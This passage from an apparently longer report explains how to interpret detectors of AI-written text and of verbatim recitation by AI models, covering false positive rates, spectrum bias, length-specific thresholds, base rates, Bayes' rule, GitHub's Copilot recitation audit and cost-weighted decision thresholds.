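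Isley and colleagues found no sign that the detectors wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones. Before the final run, they removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks that a file converter had left behind, which changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI.

The vendors claim false positive rates below 1% on their own benchmarks, and the results under the strictest labels in the admissions study support this claim. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested it on abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. At a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's 0-to-1 scale, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Of the 336 abstracts from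 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%.

Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts, but nobody knows which authors used a chatbot, so these flags are not confirmed false positives. Karr and colleagues take the gap as a sign that detectors work unevenly across disciplines, and they note that scores rise with the share of long and academic words. However, they calculated that association on a mix of original abstracts and AI rewrites, so it doesn't show that vocabulary alone triggers flags on human writing. If theologians' ordinary style looked machine-made, Pangram should also have flagged some of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged none. More AI use in some fields seems the likelier explanation, though human style may also have changed since 2015.

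### Edited writing

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers with versions edited by a professional service. Each pair had the same author and content, so any difference in score came from the editing. The same edits raised scores on some detectors and lowered them on others, and heavier editing went with larger changes in score. Across 13 detectors, false positive rates on human-written texts ranged from 0% to 100%. A detector at either extreme gives every human-written text the same verdict, so the range may reflect badly set thresholds as much as an inability to tell texts apart.

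In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set their own threshold for each of nine detectors at the score that 1% of a set of unaltered human documents exceeded. On other unaltered human documents, these thresholds flagged 1.1% in one collection and 0.9% in another, close to the intended 1%. The researchers then altered the human documents in the first collection in eleven ways and kept the thresholds fixed.

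Most alterations (misspellings, synonyms, extra spaces and changes to numbers) left the false positive rate at 2% or less for every detector. But inserting invisible characters raised it to 98% for a detector based on average word probability and to 62% for Binoculars, which compares two language models' predictions. The rate for RADAR, a trained classifier, stayed at 0%. Replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets raised the rate to about 70% for two other detectors. Removing the invisible characters before scoring brought the 98% back to 1%, so an auditor can avoid this error by normalising the text first.

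Five of the nine detectors flagged between 7% and 20% of the human documents after a paraphrasing program had rewritten them. Whether these flags are errors depends on the target condition, because a machine did choose the words. The same ambiguity arose when Karr and colleagues had a model polish the older abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. These flags would be false positives for a university that allows AI editing and correct for one that forbids it.

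### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers call it spectrum bias when a test's measured accuracy changes with the mix of easy and hard cases. A test may distinguish people with advanced disease from healthy volunteers very well, then do much worse in a clinic, where the sick patients have early symptoms and the others have similar conditions. This is separate from the base rate effect because it comes from differences among the true cases or among the innocent ones, and it changes sensitivity and specificity themselves.

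Measured sensitivity is lower if abstracts that a model only polished also count as positives. When a model wrote a new abstract from the body of an older article, Pangram caught 97% and GPTZero 84%. With equal numbers of new and polished abstracts, the figures would be 81% and 61%, and a vendor could truthfully publish either pair.

The same happens with false positives. If one human document in ten contained invisible characters, the detector that Shill and Nandi calibrated to a 1% false positive rate would flag nearly 11% of human documents. The tests of JPlag and MOSS had the opposite problem, because the contest programs they used left few innocent pairs that were easy to recognize as innocent.

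### Length and separate thresholds

Length is one source of spectrum bias that an auditor can measure for every output. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, cut human passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews to six lengths, then did the same with passages written by two open models. They set a threshold for each detector to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens and applied it at every length. Here are the false positive rates for Binoculars and for a detector that uses average log-likelihood, a measure of how predictable each token is:

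| Tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 29.4% | 24.0% | 21.9% | 16.7% | 19.1% | 6.8% |
| Log-likelihood | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

The figures at 200 tokens differ from 5% because the passages used to set the threshold were not the ones tested.

Both detectors behave roughly as theory predicts. Suppose a score is an average over tokens, with the same mean for human text at every length. Averages of few tokens vary more, and their standard deviation is proportional to 1/√*n*. A threshold set at *n*₀ tokens for a false positive rate of α lies *z* standard deviations above the mean, where *z* is 1.645 for 5%. At *n* tokens, it lies only *z*√(*n*/*n*₀) standard deviations above it, so

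false positive rate at *n* tokens = 1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. For 10 tokens and a threshold set at 200, the formula gives 36%, against the 29% measured for Binoculars.

The log-likelihood detector violates the assumption that the mean score stays the same across passage lengths. Its average score for human text was −3.46 at 200 tokens and −5.48 at 10, probably because a model has little context for predicting the opening words of a passage. Short passages therefore score well below the threshold whether a human or a machine wrote them, so the detector misses short machine passages.

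Length may not explain all of the change. News articles made up a third of the human passages at the shorter lengths but only 2.5% at 200 tokens, because few of them were that long. Shill and Nandi also found that Binoculars was stable on texts of 50 to 200 words, while RADAR wrongly flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words.

Setting a separate threshold for each passage length, using innocent passages of that length, keeps the false positive rate nearly constant across lengths. Janga and Zhan did this over 300 random divisions of their data, and the average false positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.0% for all three of their detectors at all six lengths. Each threshold has to cover a narrow range of lengths. When they used one threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human passages at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

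Short texts remain hard to judge even with separate thresholds for different lengths. With such thresholds, Binoculars caught 10.5% of machine passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan recommend giving no verdict at lengths where sensitivity is below some minimum. With a 50% minimum, only Binoculars would give verdicts, and only at 200 tokens.

Calibrating by length also does not correct for other differences between texts, such as their source. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold that flagged about 5% of human passages overall flagged 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from the news. If nine-tenths of the human text in an audit resembled Wikipedia and the rest resembled news, the false positive rate would be 12%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 2%.

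Similarity scores need the same treatment, though length may affect their errors in the opposite direction. A 12-word output has ten three-word sequences, so four stock three-word phrases can give it a containment of 40%, while a 1,002-word output would need 400 matching sequences. But if the threshold is a fixed number of consecutive matching words, a longer output has more places where a chance match could start. To show a false positive rate below 1% separately for six length bands and four kinds of text, an auditor would need at least 299 innocent outputs for each combination, or 7,176 in all.

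## What a flag means when true cases are rare

An auditor who has set a separate threshold for each length and kind of text may know the detector's false positive rate quite accurately. But a reviewer needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, which also depends on the base rate.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of copies and 1% of innocent outputs. In a million outputs, it would raise these flags at five different base rates:

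| Prevalence | Copies | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row. As copies become rarer, true flags fall from 450,000 to 90, while false flags rise from 5,000 to about 10,000 because almost none of the outputs are copies. A flag is about 99% likely to be correct in the top row, where half of the outputs are copies. Anyone who takes 99% specificity to mean that a flag is 99% certain is in effect assuming that same share of copies.

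### Bayes' rule and the break-even point

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns these counts into a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

The probability that a flagged output is a copy is the share of all outputs that are flagged copies, divided by the share of all outputs that are flagged, whether or not they are copies. At 1% prevalence, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or 47.6%.

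Most flags are therefore true only if

sensitivity × prevalence > false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

For the detector in the table, the break-even prevalence is 1.1%, or about one output in 91. When copies are rare, 1 − prevalence is almost 1, and sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. So most of a detector's flags can be correct only if its false positive rate is below the prevalence or barely above it.

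This is also why higher sensitivity only slightly increases the share of flags that are correct. At 1% prevalence, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases that share from 47.6% to 50.3%, while halving the false positive rate instead increases it to 64.5%.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the true flags by the false flags gives

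posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that an output is a copy before testing, and the posterior odds are the odds after a flag. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 90% / 1% = 90. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99 by 90 gives posterior odds of 90 to 99, which is again a probability of 47.6%. The break-even rule then requires the likelihood ratio to exceed the prior odds against a copy.

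The likelihood ratio for a missing flag is the share of copies the detector misses divided by the share of innocent outputs it doesn't flag. Here that is 10% / 99%, so an output without a flag is about a tenth as likely to be a copy as it was before the test.

The likelihood ratio of a flag is an average over all scores above the threshold, so an auditor who knows the actual score can better judge whether an output is a copy. In the bell-curve example, with innocent scores centred on 0 and copies on 2, the likelihood ratio of a score *x* is the height of the copy curve divided by the height of the innocent curve, or e^(2*x* − 2). A flag at a threshold of 3 has a likelihood ratio of about 118, while a score of exactly 3 has a ratio of 55 and a score of 4 has a ratio of 403. At 1% prevalence, the chance that the output is a copy is 54% given only the flag, 36% given a score of 3, and 80% given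 a score of 4. Auditors rarely have enough known copies to draw the curves this precisely, but a higher score is still stronger evidence of copying if copies become more common relative to innocent outputs as the score rises.

A low base rate does little to weaken the strongest evidence. If a long passage matches word for word and the odds against coincidence are a trillion to one, a prior of one in a million still leaves odds of about a million to one in favour of copying. The base rate matters most for flags near the threshold, which may be most of the flags in an audit.

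Schnell points out that a detector's score of "98% AI-generated" cannot be the probability that a machine wrote the essay unless someone has assumed a base rate. If the maker calibrated the score on equal numbers of human and machine essays, and 98% of the essays with this score were machine-written, the likelihood ratio is 98/2, or 49. In a class where one essay in a hundred is machine-written, an essay with this score has a 33% probability of being machine-written.

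A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a flag from a detector with a likelihood ratio of 90 raises the probability of copying to 0.9%. A flag from a second detector with the same ratio raises it to 45% if the two detectors' errors are independent. But two detectors that both count shared word sequences will tend to flag the same stock phrases, so the second flag adds little.

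### Screening for disease

Medicine learned this lesson from screening, where doctors test large numbers of apparently healthy people for a disease that few of them have. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Screening Mammography Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate 2007-2013* (2017) gives counts for 1,682,504 screening mammograms in the United States:

| | Cancer within a year | No cancer within a year |
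|---|---|---|
| Abnormal result | 8,529 | 186,139 |
| Normal result | 1,283 | 1,486,553 |

The test's sensitivity is 86.9% and its specificity is 88.9%, so an abnormal result has a likelihood ratio of 7.8. The odds of cancer were about 1 to 170 before the test, so they were about 1 to 22 after an abnormal result. Only 4.4% of abnormal results were followed by a cancer diagnosis within the year.

England does better on this measure. According to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025), clinics referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023–24 and found cancer in 16,677 of them, about 24%. This is higher than the American figure mostly because England has fewer false positives. English clinics screened about 1.95 million women that year, so they wrongly recalled about 2.7% of women without cancer, against 11% in the American data. They also found more cancers per woman screened,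 possibly because England invites women only every three years, which gives cancers more time to appear between screens. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 9 cancers for every 1,000 women screened the following year.

Even the English programme is well short of break-even, but it isn't meant to reach it, because an abnormal mammogram leads to further checks before any diagnosis. The English counts also leave out the cancers that screening missed, so they aren't enough to calculate its sensitivity. An audit that checks only flagged outputs can't measure its detector's sensitivity for the same reason.

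Doctors often misjudge what a positive result means. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists the relevant percentages and asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. Only 21% answered correctly, according to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*. After they learned to translate the percentages into natural frequencies, 87% did.

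Natural frequencies are counts that keep the base rate. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* gives the example of a mammogram with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 9%, in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Bayes' rule gives a positive predictive value of about 9%. Counts give the same answer without a formula. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive, so 9 of the about 98 women with positive results have cancer. Saying that a detector flags "90 in 100 copies and 1 in 100 innocent outputs" does not give natural frequencies, because it leaves out how many copies there are.

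Most people still get these problems wrong when they are reworded in natural frequencies. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24% of people solved them in that form, compared with 4% when they were given probabilities. The gynaecologists did much better, probably because they were also trained. An audit report should state the predictive value itself and not expect readers to work it out from the error rates.

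### Alarms and web pages

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the argument to software that monitors a computer network's activity logs and raises an alarm when it detects an attack. A small site with a few dozen users might log a million records a day and suffer two attacks, each leaving traces in about ten records. About 20 records in a million would then show signs of an attack, a prevalence of 0.002%.

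With perfect sensitivity and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of the alarms would be real. Lowering the sensitivity to 70% would only reduce this to 58%. But a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%, even with perfect sensitivity. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems, and that some kinds needed substantial improvement.

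The result depends on assumed numbers. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 means 100 false alarms a day. One security officer might manage to check them all. Axelsson doubted that the officer would keep doing so, because studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggest that operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. No one had done such experiments in computer security, so this part of the argument is weaker than the arithmetic. But reviewers of AI outputs could plausibly lose faith in a detector whose flags are almost always wrong.

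Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, since computers would log more and more activity while attacks were unlikely to increase as fast. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) discusses a web-scale example in which software collects documents in a rare language. The software finds 9,900 of the 10,000 documents that exist. But it searches 100 billion documents with a false positive rate of 0.01%, so it also collects 10 million documents in other languages. Only about one in a thousand of the collected documents would be in the right language.

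Even a classifier with a high area under the ROC curve can produce mostly false flags when true cases are rare. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) built a classifier that predicts which passages a model will memorise during further training. On general web text, its area was 0.997, but the model memorised only 0.015% of the passages. Of the 0.1% of passages the classifier ranked most at risk, only about 6% were true cases. The areas were lower on computer code and chat logs, at 0.94 and 0.90. Yet with another base model of similar size, between 42% and 59% of the top 1% were true cases, largely because models memorise far more code and chat logs than general web text.

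### GitHub's study of Copilot

GitHub's 2021 audit of Copilot shows the same effect with real counts. Albert Ziegler's *Research recitation* examined the Python suggestions that Copilot made to nearly 300 employees during an internal trial. The trial covered 396 "user weeks", meaning calendar weeks in which one person used Copilot on Python code.

A filter first compared the suggestions with Copilot's training code. It counted each word, punctuation mark and bracket as a "word", ignored spaces and line breaks, and kept any suggestion with an overlap of at least 60 words, or about six average lines of code. Code that the user had already typed counted towards the overlap, since Copilot might have helped to write that too.

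| Stage | Suggestions left | As a share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All Python suggestions | 453,780 | 100% |
| Overlap of at least 60 words | 473 | 1 in 959 |
| Repeats removed | 185 | 1 in 2,453 |
| Judged to be recitations | 41 | 1 in 11,068 |

Most of the removed repeats came from Copilot offering nearly the same suggestion again, for example after the programmer had typed a comment. Of the remaining 185, Ziegler set aside 144 because they were long repetitive patterns, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet or the prime numbers, or the usual way to do a common task. The other 41 had some specific overlap in code or comments. That is about one recitation for every ten weeks of one person's Copilot use, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks.

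Ziegler estimates that about 17% of the filter's finds would be recitations, but 41 out of 185 is 22%. The post does not show the calculation. The 17% most likely counts repeats. Ziegler gives the figure after noting that the filter would produce a bit more than one find per user each week, and 473 finds over 396 user weeks is 1.2. The stated confidence interval of 14% to 21% also fits a sample of 473, while a sample of 185 would give a wider one. If so, about 80 of the 473 finds were recitations or repeats of them.

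The labelling supports this. Ziegler asked other developers to help label the cases and mark any they were unsure about. They marked 34, which Ziegler gives as less than 10%, so they must have labelled more than 340 cases, and therefore repeats too.

The 17% is more useful to a programmer who sees an alert, because programmers see the repeated alerts too. The 22% is better for a lawyer who wants to know how many different passages need checking. Dividing 41 by 473 gives 9%, but this mixes the two ways of counting, since it includes repeated false flags but not repeated recitations.

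Only a fifth of the filter's flags were correct, even though it rarely flagged anything. The 144 innocent finds amount to one false flag per 3,151 suggestions. Counting every find outside the 41 distinct recitations as false, including all the repeats, gives 432, or one per 1,050, so the specificity was at least 99.9%. By the break-even rule, most flags would be correct only if false flags were rarer than true ones, but there was only one distinct recitation per 11,068 suggestions. The rule doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and prevalence here, because the rate of true flags is their product.

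The uncertain labels don't change this. If all 34 were recitations wrongly set aside, the share of true finds with repeats included would rise from 17% to 24%. If all 34 were wrongly counted as recitations, it would fall to 10%.

The number of false positives depends on the target condition. All 144 overlapped with the training code, and they count as false positives only because Ziegler was looking for something like quotation. A company that blocks all matches with public code would consider all 185 flags correct. Some auditors, on the other hand, wouldn't object to one of the 41 recitations, the text of the GNU General Public License, which Copilot suggested for an empty file. This standard open-source licence had appeared in the training data more than 700,000 times.

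Nobody checked the 453,307 suggestions that the filter left out. Ziegler thought that shorter overlaps would rarely be interesting and noted that most of the interesting cases were well above 60 words. This is some evidence that few exact copies fell just below the threshold, but not evidence about copies with changed names or wording. Ziegler gives an example of altered text that the filter would have trouble detecting even though its source is obvious. If only one in 10,000 of the unchecked suggestions was a recitation, the filter missed about 45, more than it found, so its sensitivity was under 50%. These misses would not change the share of flags that were true, which depends only on the suggestions the filter flagged.

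### The base rate belongs to the population

The rate of one recitation in 11,068 suggestions applies to those employees, writing Python with the 2021 version of Copilot, and not to AI coding assistants in general. Most of the recitations came at the start of a file, when Copilot had little context. GitHub later reported that Copilot's suggestions almost never match public code in an existing application with surrounding code, but do so far more often in an empty or nearly empty file.

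Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.03%. Suppose also that one suggestion in 500 is a recitation in nearly empty files and one in 100,000 elsewhere. With these invented rates, a flag in a nearly empty file would be true 86% of the time, and a flag elsewhere 3% of the time. An auditor who reported a single predictive value would be wrong about both. The real difference may be smaller, because the beginnings of files also contain the most boilerplate, which raises the false positive rate there.

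The developers can also change the base rate without changing the detector. After the trial, GitHub made Copilot wait for a minimum amount of file content before offering suggestions, so some of the recitations that Ziegler found would no longer appear. A larger model may raise the base rate. Borkar and colleagues trained five sizes of one model family on the same material, and in their fitted curve, memorisation of web text grows 6.8 times for every tenfold increase in size. The precision of their classifier's top 1% also rose, although the classifier did not get better at separating memorised passages from others.

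Audits that try to provoke copying have much higher base rates than ordinary use. LiCoEval prompted models with the openings of files that many projects share, and up to 2.17% of the completions met its rule for copying, about 240 times the Copilot rate. If 2% of outputs were recitations and the false positive rate stayed at one in 3,000, about 98% of the flags from a filter like Ziegler's with 90% sensitivity would be correct, compared with 22% in ordinary use. A vendor who tests a detector on such prompts can therefore truthfully report high precision, even though most of the flags a customer gets on ordinary logs will be false alarms.

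The relevant base rate for a single output is the rate among outputs produced in similar circumstances. When GEMA's testers asked ChatGPT for the chorus of a famous song, they had good reason to expect the lyrics before comparing any text. A similar string of words in an unrelated conversation would have much lower prior odds of being copied from the song.

### When the base rate is unknown

An obvious objection is that auditors seldom know the base rate. If they did, they might not need the audit. But an auditor can try a range of base rates and see which conclusions hold for all of them. The table shows the share of flags that are true for a detector with 90% sensitivity:

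| Prevalence | False positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, most flags are false in every row, so an auditor who is sure that fewer than one output in a hundred is a copy doesn't need to know the exact base rate. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, most flags are true unless copies are rarer than about one in 90,000. In the middle columns the answer depends on the row, and an honest auditor would report that the flags alone don't settle it. Sensitivity matters much less than the base rate or the false positive rate. Reducing it from 90% to 45% at most halves the share of flags that are true, while a change in the base rate can change that share a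 hundredfold.

The number of flags also carries information about the base rate. An audit cannot have more false flags than the false positive rate times the number of outputs, apart from chance variation. So

share of flags that are true ≥ 1 − (false positive rate / share of outputs flagged).

Karr and colleagues used Pangram to test abstracts for machine writing. Its false positive rate on the older abstracts was below 1% with 95% confidence, and it flagged 14.9% of the recent ones. Unless human authors have changed how they write, at most about one in 15 of the recent flags is false. This bound doesn't require an estimate of how many authors used a chatbot.

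The method fails when the share of outputs flagged is close to the false positive rate, as it usually is when true cases are rare. If a detector with a measured false positive rate of 1% flags 1.05% of outputs, the formula implies that at least about 5% of the flags are true. But if the real false positive rate is 1.05%, all of the flags may be false.

The test of the LiCoEval rule could show only that the rule's false positive rate is probably below 0.03%. If recitation were as rare as in the Copilot study, only 23% of the flags from a detector with a 0.03% false positive rate would be correct, even if the detector caught every case. To show that most flags would be correct at that base rate, Xu and colleagues would have had to test about 33,000 unseen functions without a single false flag.

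## Weighing the cost of each error

An audit can be worth doing even when most of its flags are wrong. If a missed copy could lead to a lawsuit and a false flag takes a reviewer five minutes to check, it may be worth reading a hundred flags to find one copy. But if a flag gets a student expelled, a detector that is right nine times out of ten isn't accurate enough.

### The decision rule

Suppose an output has probability *p* of being a copy. If the auditor flags it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false flag, since flagging is a mistake only when the output is innocent. If the auditor lets it pass, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

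*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false flag,

which rearranges to

*p* > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the auditor should flag outputs that are more likely than not to be copies. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false flag (a cost ratio of 200), the auditor should flag any output whose probability of being a copy is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the same rule for doctors deciding whom to treat.

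Following the rule often means acting on something that is probably not true. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank refusing a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. In this example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should then refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, but a $50 payment only if the chance is above 23%. Costs also vary between AI outputs. Missing a copy of a hit song's chorus probably matters more than missing a copy of a licence notice, so a single threshold for both is a compromise.

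Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The cost table for a well-known German loan dataset included a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. An auditor could make a similar mistake by counting $3,000 saved for each copy caught and $3,000 lost for each copy missed, which counts the same money twice and doubles the cost of a miss.

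The rule works only with accurate probabilities, and a raw similarity score is not one. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of an imaginary model that predicts cancer. Dividing all its predictions by ten leaves the area under the ROC curve unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

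### The same rule as a likelihood ratio and a slope

The odds that an output is a copy are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of its score. The auditor should therefore flag an output when

likelihood ratio > prior odds against a copy / cost ratio.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the odds against a copy are 999 to 1. If missing a copy is 200 times as costly as a false flag, a likelihood ratio of about 5 justifies a flag, compared with 999 if the two errors are equally costly.

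In the bell-curve example, a score of 1.80 has a likelihood ratio of 5 and a score of 4.45 has a ratio of 999. In a million outputs with 1,000 copies among them, a threshold of 1.80 catches about 578 copies and raises about 35,600 false flags. A threshold of 4.45 catches seven copies and raises about four false flags. If a missed copy and a false flag are equally bad, 4.45 is the best threshold for this detector when copying is this rare, even though it misses nearly all the copies.

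The rule also picks out a point on the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold slightly adds a small share of the copies to the flags and a small share of the innocent outputs. The slope of the curve is the first share divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the threshold. The best threshold is therefore the one where

slope of the ROC curve = prior odds against a copy / cost ratio.

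A threshold chosen without considering costs still implies a cost ratio. Youden's J is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, so it gives the right threshold only if the cost of a miss relative to a false flag equals the prior odds against a copy. At 0.1% prevalence, that means treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false flag. Rousson and Zumbrunn tested a Youden threshold on a model predicting death from heart disease within 30 years among 4,658 people, of whom 30% died. The threshold did well when the relative costs suited the 30% base rate, but as they moved away from that, the model soon did worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

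Plain accuracy goes wrong in the other direction because it counts both errors equally. When copying is rare, an auditor who maximised accuracy would end up near the threshold that catches seven copies in a thousand. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure of a classifier at two of them.

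### Comparing two thresholds

Suppose an auditor has a million outputs, 1,000 of them copied, and two candidate thresholds. In the totals below, one false flag has a cost of 1.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | No audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Misses | 50 | 400 | 1,000 |
| False flags | 9,990 | 100 | 0 |
| Total cost at a cost ratio of 1 | 10,040 | 500 | 1,000 |
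| Total cost at a cost ratio of 10 | 10,490 | 4,100 | 10,000 |
| Total cost at a cost ratio of 28 | 11,390 | 11,300 | 28,000 |
| Total cost at a cost ratio of 200 | 19,990 | 80,100 | 200,000 |

The loose threshold avoids 350 misses but adds 9,890 false flags, or about 28 for each miss avoided. It is therefore better than the strict threshold only if a miss does more harm than about 28 false flags. If a miss does less harm than about 10.5 false flags, the loose threshold is worse than not auditing, despite its 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

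*Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2006) gives a general formula for the break-even point. Two points on an ROC plot have the same expected cost when the slope of the line joining them equals the prior odds against a true case divided by the cost ratio. Here the slope is (95% − 60%) / (1% − 0.01%), or about 35.4, so the break-even cost ratio is 999 / 35.4, or about 28.

The break-even cost ratio rises as copies become rarer, from 2.8 at a prevalence of 1% to 283 at 0.01%. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, the loose threshold would be worth using only if a miss cost more than about 23,600 false flags.

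### Who pays, and how much

A false flag that blocks an output deprives the user of something lawful and possibly useful. When Copilot discards a matching suggestion, the programmer may never know it existed. That loss is probably small, though it has no market price because nobody sells such suggestions individually. A false accusation can do far more harm to a student or an employee, who may lose both time and reputation, and this harm has no market price either. The harm can be worse still when a service reports a user to the authorities over a false match with known child abuse material.

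The cost of review is easier to estimate. If a reviewer takes five minutes per flag, the loose threshold's 9,990 false flags take about 830 hours, roughly five months of full-time work, and the strict threshold's 100 take about eight hours. At an assumed $60 an hour, each false flag costs $5. Careful review costs more. Xu and colleagues recruited eight reviewers, who made 264 judgements on 33 flagged pairs.

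Part of the harm from a miss falls on rights holders. A songwriter may lose licence fees, while a programmer who shared code in return for credit loses only that credit, which has no price. The developer may also have to pay damages.

In the United States, statutory damages run from $200 to $150,000 per infringed work, depending on the harm caused and whether the infringer acted wilfully, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. If the use was fair, the defendant owes nothing. The cost of a missed copy can therefore vary 750-fold, even before accounting for the likelihood of a lawsuit.

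The best-known figure comes from the authors' case against Anthropic. In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement for more than 482,000 books, or about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees and other costs, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

The $3,000 figure comes from a settlement over books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, so it doesn't measure the cost of a missed copy. The court had already ruled that training on books was fair use and had left the downloads for trial. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) states that "no claims based on the output of AI models are released", so an author can accept the money and still sue over a chatbot's answer.

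The $3,000 also applies only to books that have an ISBN or an Amazon number and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time by their owners. Anthropic downloaded about 7 million works, and the total settlement spread over all of them is about $214 each. The settlement amount also reflects the authors' risk of losing at trial and getting nothing.

Total statutory damages depend as much on what counts as one work as on the amount awarded per work. In the New York Times case, the publishers want the court to award damages per article, not per issue of the newspaper. The Times is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024. At the $200 minimum, damages would be about $1.2 billion if counted per article, but about $7 million if counted per issue, because a daily paper prints about 35,000 issues in that time.

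With false flags at $5 each, the loose threshold pays for itself if a missed copy costs more than about $141 on average. That average depends on how often a missed copy leads to a payment:

| Payment per copied work | Chance of payment at which the loose threshold breaks even |
|---|---|
| $200 (statutory minimum) | 71% |
| $3,000 (Anthropic settlement) | 4.7% |
| $150,000 (statutory maximum) | 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,060 |

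There is little evidence about the chance that a copied output leads to a legal claim. Most users who receive a copied paragraph have no reason to tell its author, which suggests the chance is low, but a rights holder who finds one copy may look for more. Damages are also counted per work, so a developer whose model recites one song to a thousand users does not owe a thousand awards. A calculation based on damages leaves out anything that can't be measured in money.

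### When the costs are uncertain

Drummond and Holte designed cost curves for people who don't know the exact costs. The horizontal axis combines the costs with the base rate in a single number between 0 and 1:

(prevalence × cost of a miss) / (prevalence × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × cost of a false flag).

The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every output wrong. Each threshold is a straight line from its false positive rate on the left to the share of copies it misses on the right. The loose threshold's line runs from 1% to 5%, and the strict threshold's line runs from 0.01% to 40%. The lines cross at 0.0275 on the horizontal axis, and the strict threshold has the lower expected cost to the left of that point. Flagging nothing is a diagonal line from 0 to 100%.

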